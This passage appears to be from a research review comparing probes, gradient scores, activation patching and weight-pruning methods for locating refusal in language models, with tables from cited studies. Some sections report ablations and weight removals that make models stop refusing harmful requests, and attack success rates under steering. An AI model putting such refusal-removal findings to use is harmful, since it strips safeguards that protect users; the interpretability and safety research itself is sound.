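In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but only 0% to 43% accurate on harmful prompts from two other datasets. The paper reports accuracy but not AUROC, so part of this drop could come from a shift in scores, as in the example above.

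Their other tests give more direct evidence that the probes relied on wording. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes mostly classified them as harmless. The table shows accuracy on versions of the AdvBench dataset. In the last two columns, the correct answer is "harmless".

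| Model | Original harmful prompts | Harmless content, same structure | Harmless content, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Single words also caused the probes to misclassify prompts. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest as harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The models did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful, with at least 96.5% accuracy on every dataset. But the researchers didn't report this test for the rewritten prompts, so we don't know whether the models would have classified those correctly.

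In three models, probes on the first layer scored 94% to 98% on familiar datasets, and they failed on new ones about as badly as probes on later layers. Probes on base models, which have had no safety training, gave similar results. With prompts like those in the familiar datasets, probe scores would be close to their maximum at every layer, so they wouldn't help locate refusal. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* gives a similar warning about AUROC measured on familiar data.

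### Information that the model does not use

Even a probe that has learned the right concept may rely on a signal that does not affect refusal. Suppose a site carries one signal for violent words and another for harmful intent, and the two agree on 95% of prompts. If only the second affects the refusal score, a probe could rely entirely on the first and still be 95% accurate, even though removing that signal would not change the score.

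Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared a probe with a gradient score on a task about truth rather than refusal. They told Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true. They split one layer's activations into sparse features and ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and separately by the size of the gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.10.

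Ablating 16 of the shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Part of the mismatch came from ranking features by the probe's weights, which ignores how active each feature is. When the researchers took activity into account, the 16 features they selected flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that best matched the weights.

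Different directions can also be equally accurate. In the study of medical errors, two sets of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.23 to 0.54 but classified the errors almost equally well. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a refusal probe trained on activations after a normalisation step. A probe trained on the activations before that step was just as accurate, but pushing the model along the new direction had only half the effect on its replies.

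### Separation and causal effect by layer

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* compares the separation of harmful and harmless prompts with causal effect in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers calculated a refusal direction at every layer from 484 harmful and 484 harmless prompts. They measured separation with Cohen's d, the distance between the two groups' average positions along the direction, divided by the groups' typical spread. Cohen's d measures the same kind of separation as a probe would, though they did not train one.

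Separation peaked in layers 6 to 10, where d stayed between 2.39 and 2.49. If the positions in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, this range corresponds to AUROCs of 0.954 to 0.961.

The causal effects differed much more. At the layer with the highest separation, the model still refused 9 of 16 harmful prompts after the researchers removed the direction, and it refused 13 of 16 harmless ones after they added it. They found no strength of intervention at which this layer passed both tests. The layer with a d of 2.39 passed both. There, the model refused no harmful prompts after removal and 15 of 16 harmless ones after addition. The researchers used this layer for the rest of the study, but would have picked a different one if they had chosen by separation alone.

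With only 16 prompts per test, small differences mean little, but 9 against 0 is unlikely to be chance. The tests also seem unstable, because adding the direction caused 13 refusals at one layer and 14 at another, but none at a layer between them. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so the strength of the intervention may matter as much as the layer.

Foo and Lee found an even larger gap in their main audio model. Harmful and benign prompts were almost perfectly separable (AUROC of at least 0.997) at every layer they tested in the text part of the model. Yet removing the direction at an early layer lowered the refusal score by only 0.10, about a seventieth of the effect at a middle layer. Removing the directions at that early layer and the next seven together lowered the score by 6.01. The early layers may therefore matter more than single ablations suggest, with later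 layers compensating for the loss. But one of the eight layers had a large effect by itself, which could explain most of the result.

How the harm signal changes between layers may be more informative than its strength. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, removing the harm direction at a layer near the signal's steepest rise cut refusals from about 94% to about 60%. The same ablation at one early and one late layer cut them by only 5 to 8 percentage points. Three layers are too few to show that the steepest rise is the best guide.

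Late layers may also carry the wording of a refusal more than the reason for it, so a probe that detects refusal there may be detecting the choice of words. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B into parts, one of them tied to harmful content. Ablating this part had almost no effect on replies to harmful requests at an early layer and a clear effect at a late one. At the late layer, it also affected answers to questions about the model itself, although the uncertainty was large. Some replies changed from first-person refusals to warnings that the request was dangerous.

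### Choosing a layer by probe score

In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from refusing harmless requests in which the user expresses distress. They trained a probe at each layer to predict refusal from the last token of the prompt, then chose the layer whose probe had the highest AUROC (0.998 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.990 in Qwen3-8B).

The causal evidence for the probe's direction was mixed. In Llama, steering the model towards refusal along the probe's direction raised refusals of harmless requests by 6.8 percentage points, while steering along a random direction lowered them by 1.6. In Qwen, each direction raised refusals by 2.6 points, though the probe's direction changed the first-token refusal score slightly more (0.41 compared with 0.26).

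The final method uses 32 sparse features close to the probe's direction, which worked better than the direction alone. Miao and colleagues compared the chosen layer with an adjacent layer and the last layer. The table shows how often the models refused harmless requests from distressed users.

| Where the method acts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original model) | 21.35% | 22.91% |
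| Layer with the highest probe score | 7.29% | 7.29% |
| Adjacent layer | 7.81% | 13.02% |
| Last layer | 16.15% | 24.48% |

The chosen layer did best in both models. In Llama, its advantage over the adjacent layer is so small that a single request could account for it. The advantage was larger in Qwen, but so was the drop in MMLU score, from 65.0% to 61.5%, compared with 62.9% for the adjacent layer. The researchers reported no results for more distant layers except the last, so the experiment shows that a probe can find a workable layer but not that it finds the best one.

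Miao and colleagues also trained their probes to predict refusal, whereas the separation in Llama-3.2-3B was between harmful and harmless requests. A probe for refusal may better predict where an intervention will work.

### Why late positions collect information

Most language models use causal attention, so the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin "How do I kill a", but one is about a Python process and the other is about a person, their activations at "kill" are identical at every layer, and no probe at that position can tell the requests apart.

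The last token of the request is the first position that can draw on the whole request, and the template tokens follow it. *COSMIC* (2025) calculates candidate refusal directions only from the last five template positions, partly to pick up less of the request's content. The template tokens are the same in every prompt, while a request can end with a question mark, a full stop or a word about its subject.

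### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the request with the last template token. Harmfulness is hard to separate from refusal on most prompts because models mainly refuse harmful requests. The researchers therefore also collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that the models refused.

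At each position, they calculated the average activation for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. They then checked which average the unusual cases were closer to. One of their measures is the difference between two cosine similarities:

$$c(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares how requests group at the last token of the request, the last template token and neighbouring positions. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the other harmless ones. At the last template token, requests grouped by whether the model refused them. Only the last token of the request grouped both unusual cases by harmfulness in all the models.

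Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. The later position might also represent harmfulness, but the model might have misjudged the unusual requests by then. To test this, they calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last template token. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. The researchers then added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

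With a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is weak evidence about the refusal direction because "No" was already the correct answer. In another example, from the slides by Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction with a harmful request led to "No" instead of "Certainly". If that direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The slides also report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2.

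In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making words associated with refusal more likely. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ than that the refusal direction has any particular meaning.

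The separation between positions is also only partial. Miao and colleagues trained probes to predict refusal at both the end of the user's turn and the end of the prompt. At their chosen layers, the AUROCs at these two positions were 0.988 and 0.998 in Llama, and 0.981 and 0.990 in Qwen. In early and middle layers, probes at the earlier position did slightly better. Refusal is readable at both positions partly because it coincides with harmfulness on most requests, and their prompts weren't selected to separate the two.

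### What this means for a gradient score at one position

If harm detection and refusal happen at different positions, a gradient score taken at only one position will miss part of the process. Suppose one head detects harm at the end of the request, and a later head copies the result to the last template token, where it raises the refusal score by 4. If all the effects are linear, attribution patching gives the detecting head a score of 4 at the end of the request and 0 at the last template token. The copying head gets 0 at the end of the request and 4 at the last template token. A researcher who ranks heads only at the last template token will find the copying head and conclude that the detecting head is irrelevant.

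Scoring more positions takes no extra passes. The scores are best reported separately for each position, since summing them would give both heads a score of 4 and hide the difference in what they do. Scores at the end of the request also need more careful contrast pairs, because if the harmful prompts end in nouns and the harmless ones in question marks, the activation difference will include the difference between those endings.

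### Diffusion language models

The order of positions matters less in diffusion language models because each position can attend to every other, including later ones. These models start with a masked reply and fill in its tokens over several steps. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, calculated refusal directions at template tokens before and after the request in three such models.

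In a causal model, the tokens before the request have the same activations whatever the user asks, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts there is exactly zero. In two of the diffusion models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, some directions from before the request affected refusal about as strongly as those from after it, though the best direction in each came from after it. The third model, MMaDA-8B, refused less to begin with, and its results didn't point to particular layers or positions.

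For these models, a gradient map also has to cover the generation steps. Shnaidman and colleagues found that interventions had the most effect in early steps and in middle to late layers. A map based only on the last template token, or only on the final step, could miss the most influential sites.

### Refusal that forms during the reply

In a causal model, activations at positions in the reply depend on the request and everything the model has written so far, so they can contain information that no position in the prompt has. If the first word is "I" with probability 0.6 and "Sure" with probability 0.4, the same activations at the end of the prompt will come before both refusals and answers. The randomly sampled first word then affects what follows, and no probe on the prompt can predict it with certainty.

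A reply's first word doesn't fully determine whether the model refuses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a test on 30 prompts that the model normally refused. After one strong push away from refusal at the start of the reply, no reply opened with a refusal phrase, but a judge still classified 17% as refusals because the model refused in some other way or later in the reply.

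*HARC* (2026) reports that a model can recognise harmful content while writing a reply and still not refuse. To study this, researchers would have to train probes at several positions in the reply and calculate a new refusal score for each.

### Where the gradient is flat

Probes can be most useful as a supplement to gradient scores where the gradient is close to zero. In the earlier example of saturated attention, the gradient at the harmful word was tiny, although activation patching there had a large effect. A probe at that word could show that information about harm was present, which would be a good reason to try patching there despite the low gradient score.

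A probe can detect harmful requests accurately at a site that has no effect on the model's output. After the last layer, the model uses only the activation at the final position to choose the next token. The last layer's output at the end of the request is not used, so its gradient is exactly zero and patching it would change nothing. A probe could still score well there, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote at that position. It could score equally well at a site that does affect the output, so it would take patching or ablation to tell the two apart.

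## How often the methods agree about refusal

At least six studies compare methods of locating refusal, or one method's results on different data. None of them runs gradient scores, activation patching, ablation and probing on the same model, prompts and units, so they don't yield a single rate of agreement. They also define agreement differently. Two methods can both locate refusal in the last few layers but pick different heads there, or pick the same head but differ on whether it promotes or suppresses refusal.

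Three of the studies rank sites by their activations. Liu and colleagues tested perturbation probing against gradient scores on single neurons, and Nguyen and colleagues ran both attribution patching and activation patching. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, compared a gradient score with a direct breakdown of the refusal logit.

The other three look for refusal in the weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made an early comparison of several methods. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* tests whether such methods pick the same weights on different datasets. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, compared a gradient score with scores learned by training.

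| Study | Models | Unit | Methods | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Six Qwen and Llama models, 2B to 14B | Neurons | Perturbation probing, three gradient scores | Fall in refusal score after ablation | Integrated gradients best in 5 of 12 comparisons, perturbation probing in 3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama, Gemma and Qwen, 8B to 9B | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Attribution patching, activation patching | Sign of the effect | Signs differ for many components |
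| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B | Whole blocks | Gradient × activation, logit breakdown | Sign and layer | Agree on the last layer |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Whole blocks | Gradient × activation, logit breakdown | Sign and layer | Disagree about attention |
| *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* | Four models, 7B to 13B | Single weights | SNIP (uses gradients) | Overlap across ten datasets | 0.28 to 0.46 |
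| *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* | The same four | Single weights | Wanda (no gradients) | Overlap across ten datasets | 0.55 to 0.72 |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama, 1B and 8B | Rows of weights | Learned scores, expected gradients | Refusal and general skills after changing the chosen weights | Similar effect on refusal, but the gradient choice cost more skill |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-2 chat, 7B and 13B | Weights and heads | SNIP, Wanda, probes | Refusal and general skills after removal | Best result after excluding weights needed for ordinary tasks |

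### Neurons chosen with and without gradients

Liu and colleagues compared perturbation probing, their forward-pass score based on a fixed weight for each neuron, with saliency, gradient × activation and integrated gradients. They took the top 10 and top 50 neurons from each method, set their contributions to zero and measured the change in the refusal score. A negative figure means the score fell, as expected if the neurons promote refusal.

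| Model | Neurons ablated | Saliency | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Perturbation probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 10 | +31.6% | +13.4% | −2.1% | +4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | −10.0% | −37.4% | −40.7% | −56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | −5.5% | −27.6% | −31.5% | −26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | −12.6% | −37.8% | −48.5% | −50.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | −18.7% | +15.1% | +4.5% | +3.6% |
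| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | −12.1% | −25.2% | −22.2% | −10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50 | −31.6% | −29.6% | −29.8% | −29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | −51.7% | −45.1% | −37.5% | −61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | −37.4% | −46.7% | −63.0% | −56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50 | −40.8% | −54.6% | −64.1% | −58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50 | −20.8% | −40.3% | −49.4% | −33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | −38.2% | −41.5% | −43.4% | −30.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that perturbation probing does better on Qwen models and gradients do better on Llama models. The results support the Llama claim, since a gradient score came first in all four rows. Support for the Qwen claim comes mostly from Qwen3-4B, since integrated gradients came first in both rows for Qwen2.5-7B and one of the two for Qwen2.5-14B. The choice between gradient formulas mattered more than the choice between gradients and forward passes. Averaged over the six models,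 ablating 50 neurons lowered the refusal score by 47.9% for integrated gradients, 44.9% for perturbation probing, 43.0% for gradient × activation and 36.8% for saliency.

Small gaps in the table mean little, because the results vary with the prompts. In Qwen3-4B, ablating the 50 neurons from perturbation probing lowered the score by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 56.6% on 200 new ones. Ablating just the top ten lowered it by 56.2% in the comparison with gradients but by only 1.8% on the 200 new prompts, so the rows for ten neurons are weak evidence for either method.

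In the 2B model, ablating saliency's top ten neurons raised the refusal score by 31.6%, so as a group they worked against refusal. This can happen even when the gradient is calculated correctly, because saliency ignores the direction of a neuron's effect and can rank neurons that oppose refusal as highly as those that promote it. Liu and colleagues argue that their method avoids this problem by keeping the sign, but its final ranking discards the sign, and ablating its top ten neurons raised the score slightly in two of the six models. Ablating the top 50 neurons from any of the four methods lowered the 2B model's score by about 30%.

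Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to gradients finding neurons that are important for any task. That is hard to reconcile with using the gradient of a refusal score, which depends on refusal by definition. Indirect effects more likely explain part of the gap between model families. Perturbation probing counts only a neuron's direct path to the output. In Qwen3-4B, the sum of these direct contributions predicted the effect of ablating 50 neurons to within 3.7%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the real effect was 11% larger than predicted for 50 neurons and 37% larger for 1,000. A gradient also estimates indirect effects, which would help more in Llama, but 11% seems too small to explain the whole difference.

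The test also favours gradient × activation, because it sets neurons to zero and gradient × activation estimates the effect of that exact change. Perturbation probing instead estimates the effect of moving from one prompt to another. Attribution patching is the closest gradient method to perturbation probing, since it uses the same change in activation, but it wasn't among the three gradient scores tested. So we can't tell whether perturbation probing did well on Qwen3-4B because it avoids gradients or because it compares two prompts.

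The two methods become almost identical when applied to Gemma models. These models normalise the output of each layer as well as its input, so a fixed weight no longer describes a neuron's direct effect. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the slope of the refusal score at each neuron instead. Multiplying that slope by the change in activation gives attribution patching.

The table doesn't show how many neurons the methods had in common. Perturbation probing gave consistent results when Liu and colleagues changed only the prompts. The lists from two random halves of the prompts shared 47 of 50 neurons. When they altered the harmful prompts in three ways, any two lists shared 31 to 36 neurons. Using a different refusal token cut the overlap to 15. When they ranked neurons separately for each of the first four tokens of a refusal, the lists shared only 1 to 5. Two studies could easily name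 different "refusal neurons" because one scored the token "I" and the other scored "can't".

### Neurons that control the wording

Liu and colleagues also ablated their 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B and examined the model's complete replies to 520 harmful prompts. About 80% of the replies changed in form, but only three counted as harmful compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. In 57% of cases, the model replaced a stock phrase such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" with a warning that the activity was illegal or unethical. The researchers conclude that the neurons govern which refusal template the model uses more than whether it refuses.

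This conclusion depends on how the replies are judged. Another 18% of the replies were unclear, including some that began as a story or an article on the harmful topic. In a smaller test with replies of up to 60 tokens, the researchers judged that the same ablation turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. The larger test is probably the better guide because it has more prompts and a separate category for warnings.

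The comparison graded all four methods on the refusal score, so it largely tested how well they find neurons that affect the first word of the response. In Qwen3-4B, that score fell by more than half even though the model still declined nearly every request in substance. So even perfect agreement between the methods would not have shown which part of the model determines whether it refuses.

The wording neurons also vary by subject. When Liu and colleagues ranked neurons using only prompts about suicide, 33 of the top 50 were also on the general list, but the general list's top neuron wasn't among the top 500. Ablating the neurons on the general list turned 7 of 17 replies about suicide from unclear answers into refusals. A researcher who compared a gradient ranking from one subject with an ablation on another could mistake the difference between subjects for an error in the gradient.

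### Attribution and activation patching with opposite signs

Nguyen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. They trained each base model separately on example replies, on example replies with written reasoning about whether the request is harmful, and on pairs of better and worse replies. In the five layers with the largest effects, they compared each feed-forward block's attribution patching score with its effect measured by activation patching.

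They report that the sign differed for many components, most clearly in models trained with reasoning. They plot the values without counting the sign flips, so there is no error rate to compare with those from other tasks. They suggest that the flips occur because attribution patching captures only a component's direct effect, but a full backward pass also carries the effects through later layers. If the flips are real, they are more likely to come from curvature or from positive and negative effects that nearly cancel.

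Some of the sign flips may also come from how the scores were normalized. Nguyen and colleagues divide each activation patching effect by the refusal score on the harmless prompt minus the score on the harmful one, which is normally a negative number. Suppose the refusal score is 6 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one, and replacing a block's activation with the one from the harmless prompt lowers the score from 6 to 4. Activation patching gives (−2)/(−8), or +0.25, while a perfectly accurate attribution score is −2. Nguyen and colleagues describe the division only for activation patching. Unless they also divided the attribution scores by −8 before plotting them, every estimate with the correct sign would look like a flip, and every apparent match would have the wrong sign. They have released their results for each component, so this should be easy to check.

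Even with consistent signs, the reliability of the activation patching ranking limits how closely the two rankings can agree. To measure that reliability, Nguyen and colleagues resampled their 256 prompt pairs 1,000 times and calculated the average rank correlation between the original ranking and the rankings from the resamples.

| Model | Example replies | Replies with reasoning | Preference pairs |
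|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

In the two Gemma versions with low figures, all the tested components had similar effects, so small changes in the prompts were enough to reorder them. A gradient method that ranks those components differently isn't necessarily wrong. The top component was more stable, staying in the top five in at least 79% of the resamples in every version. Running the model also adds noise. In two runs of the same Gemma version with matched settings, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched between refusal and compliance.

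The comparison can't reveal heads that the gradient missed, because Nguyen and colleagues ran activation patching only on the five heads with the highest gradient scores.

### Blocks that push refusal up and down

Kompella and Mahajan studied why Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, answers more harmful requests in some languages than in others. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so nearly every layer has a set of smaller networks called experts instead of a single feed-forward network, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.

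One study compared two ways of attributing refusals to whole blocks. Direct logit attribution multiplies a block's output by the vector that converts the final residual stream into the refusal token's logit. This leaves out the block's indirect effects through later layers. Gradient × activation includes an estimate of them.

In the last layer, both methods gave the expert block a positive score (+2.5 with direct attribution and +9.5 with gradient × activation) and the attention block a negative score (−2.0 and −8.9). Kompella and Mahajan take this as evidence that the experts produce the refusal while attention suppresses it. The methods disagreed about the expert block one layer earlier, which scored −3.0 with direct attribution and about zero with gradient × activation. A later block can offset a direct effect, so this disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either method is wrong.

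The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The two methods should agree on the last expert block because only a normalisation step and the conversion into logits come after it, so its direct effect is its whole effect. Arithmetic also partly explains why the gradient scores match in size. Most current models rescale the residual stream before each block and before the output, so making the whole vector longer does not change the output. The gradient × activation scores of everything added at a position, including the starting embedding, therefore sum to zero. If one block scores +9.5 and most of the others score about zero, something else has to score close to −9.5.

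The arithmetic doesn't determine which block gets the negative score or whether changing that block affects replies. Kompella and Mahajan tested the effect on replies using harmful prompts that the model had previously answered. They measured how many of these prompts the model refused after the change and how much worse it became at predicting ordinary text.

| Change to the last layer or its top-ranked heads | Prompts that changed to refusal | Perplexity relative to the original |
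|---|---|---|
| Attention output halved | 54% | 1.09 |
| Attention output reduced to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Expert output doubled | 50% (six prompts, degraded replies) | 2.16 |
| Output of the always-active expert tripled | 0% | 23.7 |
| Top eight heads edited | 3% | 1.01 |
| Top four heads removed | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention output had the effect the gradient predicted, and it made the model refuse only 1 of 35 harmless prompts. There is no result for halving it in another layer, so part of the effect could come from weakening attention in any layer.

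Editing the top-ranked heads had no measurable effect compared with the unedited model, which refused 3% of these prompts. The gradient and a second ranking method shared four of the top heads, but this agreement did not guarantee that the heads mattered on their own. Other heads in the block may have the same function. The test was also weak, as Kompella and Mahajan acknowledge, because most replies were cut off before the model had either answered or refused. The replies in the halving experiment were not cut off.

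The researchers repeated the attribution on Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, and this time the methods disagreed about attention. Direct attribution gave attention almost no role. Gradient × activation gave an attention block several layers before the end a score of −10.2, exactly balancing the +10.2 of the last expert block. The two results are compatible because an attention block that acts through later layers can have a large total effect without a direct one, and direct attribution isn't designed to detect indirect effects.

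It is less clear whether the gradient was right about that block. Kompella and Mahajan report that damping it left perplexity unchanged but give no figure for the rise in refusal. Amplifying the expert blocks raised refusals by 24 percentage points, to 59%, before the text broke down.

### Reading harm and writing the refusal

In Sarvam-30B, the attribution methods point to the last layer, but Kompella and Mahajan found that intervening near the middle had a stronger effect on refusal. They calculated a harm direction from harmful and harmless prompts. Refusals and compliant replies were furthest apart along this direction in the tenth of 19 layers. Adding it near the middle at every step of the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had answered, and affected only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size changed about 13%. When they varied the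 layer, the effect fell from 93% at an early-middle layer to 29% about three-quarters of the way through the model.

The harm direction was almost unrelated to the change in activations that accompanied a refusal. Their cosine similarity was at most 0.10 at every layer. Results that point to the middle layers therefore don't conflict with results that point to the last layer, because a probe or a harm direction shows where the model represents a request as harmful, while an attribution of the refusal token shows what produces that token.

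The timing of the intervention also mattered, as Kompella and Mahajan changed the reply only when they added the harm direction again for each new token. When they added it in a single forward pass, the refusal token became more likely in the next few layers, but the effect had vanished by the output. A gradient score calculated in one pass measures this fading effect, so it could give the middle layers a low score even though they have a large influence over the whole reply. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before answering, and timing may matter less in models that don't.

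Nguyen and colleagues also found that the two measures peaked in different layers. In most of their models, the refusal direction was longest, relative to the size of the activations, in the middle to late layers, while activation patching had its largest effects near the last layer, as patching the whole residual stream usually does.

They then pushed the models towards refusal at each of these two groups of layers. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, the success rate of attack prompts fell from 36.0% to 17.2% when they used the layers with the longest refusal direction, and from 38.0% to 32.8% when they used the layers with the largest patching effects. In the Qwen model trained on example replies, a moderate push lowered the rate from 32.8% to 15.6% at the first group and from 31.2% to 29.6% at the second, with little change in general knowledge. Doubling the push at the first group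 cut the rate to 5.6% but also roughly halved the model's accuracy on knowledge questions. Each figure comes from a single run on 250 prompts.

Activation patching gave a correct result for the late layers in these models, but it measures where replacing the activation changes the first-token score most. That is a poor guide to where adding a fixed vector will change the reply.

### Which weights matter, and on which dataset

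Work on locating refusal in the weights has its own methods. Wei and colleagues compared several of them in 2024, using the Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. SNIP and Wanda, which both come from research on shrinking networks, give each weight w a score:

$$S_{\text{SNIP}} = \text{average of } \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|, \qquad S_{\text{Wanda}} = |w| \cdot \lVert x \rVert$$

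The loss L measures how unlikely a refusal is under the model as the reply to a harmful prompt, and x is the input that the weight multiplies, collected over the replies. SNIP is the equivalent of gradient × activation for weights. It estimates how much L would change if the weight were zero, but taking the absolute value removes the sign, so SNIP can select weights that work against refusal. Wanda doesn't use gradients or the loss.

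As a third method, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head and selected the heads that best separated harmful from harmless instructions. They also took the weights with high SNIP scores on refusals and excluded those with high scores on ordinary tasks. They report that this last method isolated refusal best. It picked about 3% of the weights, and removing them made the models far less likely to refuse while mostly preserving their general abilities.

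The comparison is uneven because the plain SNIP and Wanda lists were much shorter than the list that excluded weights needed for ordinary tasks, and the probes selected whole heads instead of single weights. Probes also measure whether a head separates harmful from harmless prompts, which it can do without contributing to refusal. Still, the gain from excluding weights needed for ordinary tasks suggests that a plain gradient ranking mixes weights for refusal with weights for general language ability.

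*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* tests whether such lists depend on the harmful prompts. The researchers applied each method to ten datasets of the same size and divided the number of weights or neurons on all ten lists by the number on at least one. They then removed anything that the same method selected on ordinary instructions. Besides SNIP and Wanda, they tested SafeNeuron, which selects neurons whose removal changes the model's internal representation of harmful queries, and NLSR, which works on the small weight matrices added to a model to fine-tune it with less compute.

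| Method | Overlap across ten datasets | After removing general-purpose parts |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The researchers describe most of the results as low to moderate overlap and conclude that the methods don't find a stable safety region. That is a fair reading against the ideal of 1, but the measure is strict. If ten lists of 100 weights have 80 in common, and the other 20 on each list appear on no other, the overlap is 80 divided by 280, or 0.29. SNIP's lowest result could therefore come from lists that share most of their weights. Ten lists that each picked 3% of the weights at random would have essentially none in common, so the overlap isn't due to chance.

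Wanda's higher overlap doesn't make it a better guide to refusal. Its scores depend partly on the size of each weight, which is the same for every dataset, so the ten lists tend to be more alike. If one weight is five times as large as its neighbour, Wanda ranks it higher unless its input is less than a fifth as large as the neighbour's. Removing the weights that also matter for ordinary instructions cut Wanda's overlap by about half, which suggests that much of the overlap came from weights that aren't specific to refusal.

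The overlap also depends on the cut-off. With SNIP on Llama-2-7B, it was 0.29 for the top 1% of weights and rose to 0.42 with other cut-offs. SafeNeuron and NLSR use different units and thresholds, so the table doesn't show which method is most reliable. It also doesn't show whether two methods would choose the same weights on the same dataset.

Differences between the datasets explain part of the disagreement. Nine of the ten came from one source and the tenth from the original study of each method. In one test of SafeNeuron, the overlap fell by 23.7% when the original study's dataset was added last, but by only 3.3% when the last one added was the ninth from the common source. The researchers also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm. Datasets with more similar meanings gave more similar lists with SNIP and Wanda (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77), but the correlations were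 only 0.12 to 0.28 with SafeNeuron.

Some of this variation may reflect real differences within the model. If a model uses partly different weights to refuse requests about drugs and about cybercrime, a good method should produce different lists for the two topics. Whatever its cause, the variation is a problem for anyone who wants to find one region and protect it. The study measures only which weights are on the lists, so removing the weights on one list could still have the same effect on refusal as removing those on another, even if the lists overlap little.

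The researchers also tried to reproduce an earlier finding of "safety layers", a few consecutive layers in the middle of the model. The original method first compares activations on harmful and ordinary prompts to see where they start to diverge, and this stage gave consistent results across ten datasets. The second stage sets the exact boundaries by scaling layers up or down and counting how many harmless prompts the model refuses. The researchers built their own GPT-4 judge to count refusals, but couldn't reproduce the original counts or find a unique set of layers across three datasets.

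### Scores learned by training

Arora and colleagues took a different approach to the weights with Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a score for every unit by training. Each training step keeps a randomly chosen number of the top-scoring units, replaces the rest with values from another run or another version of the model, and adjusts the scores to preserve the behaviour under study. They show that a single simple training step gives a version of integrated gradients, so any advantage over that method has to come from the later steps, which adjust each unit's score while taking the other units into account.

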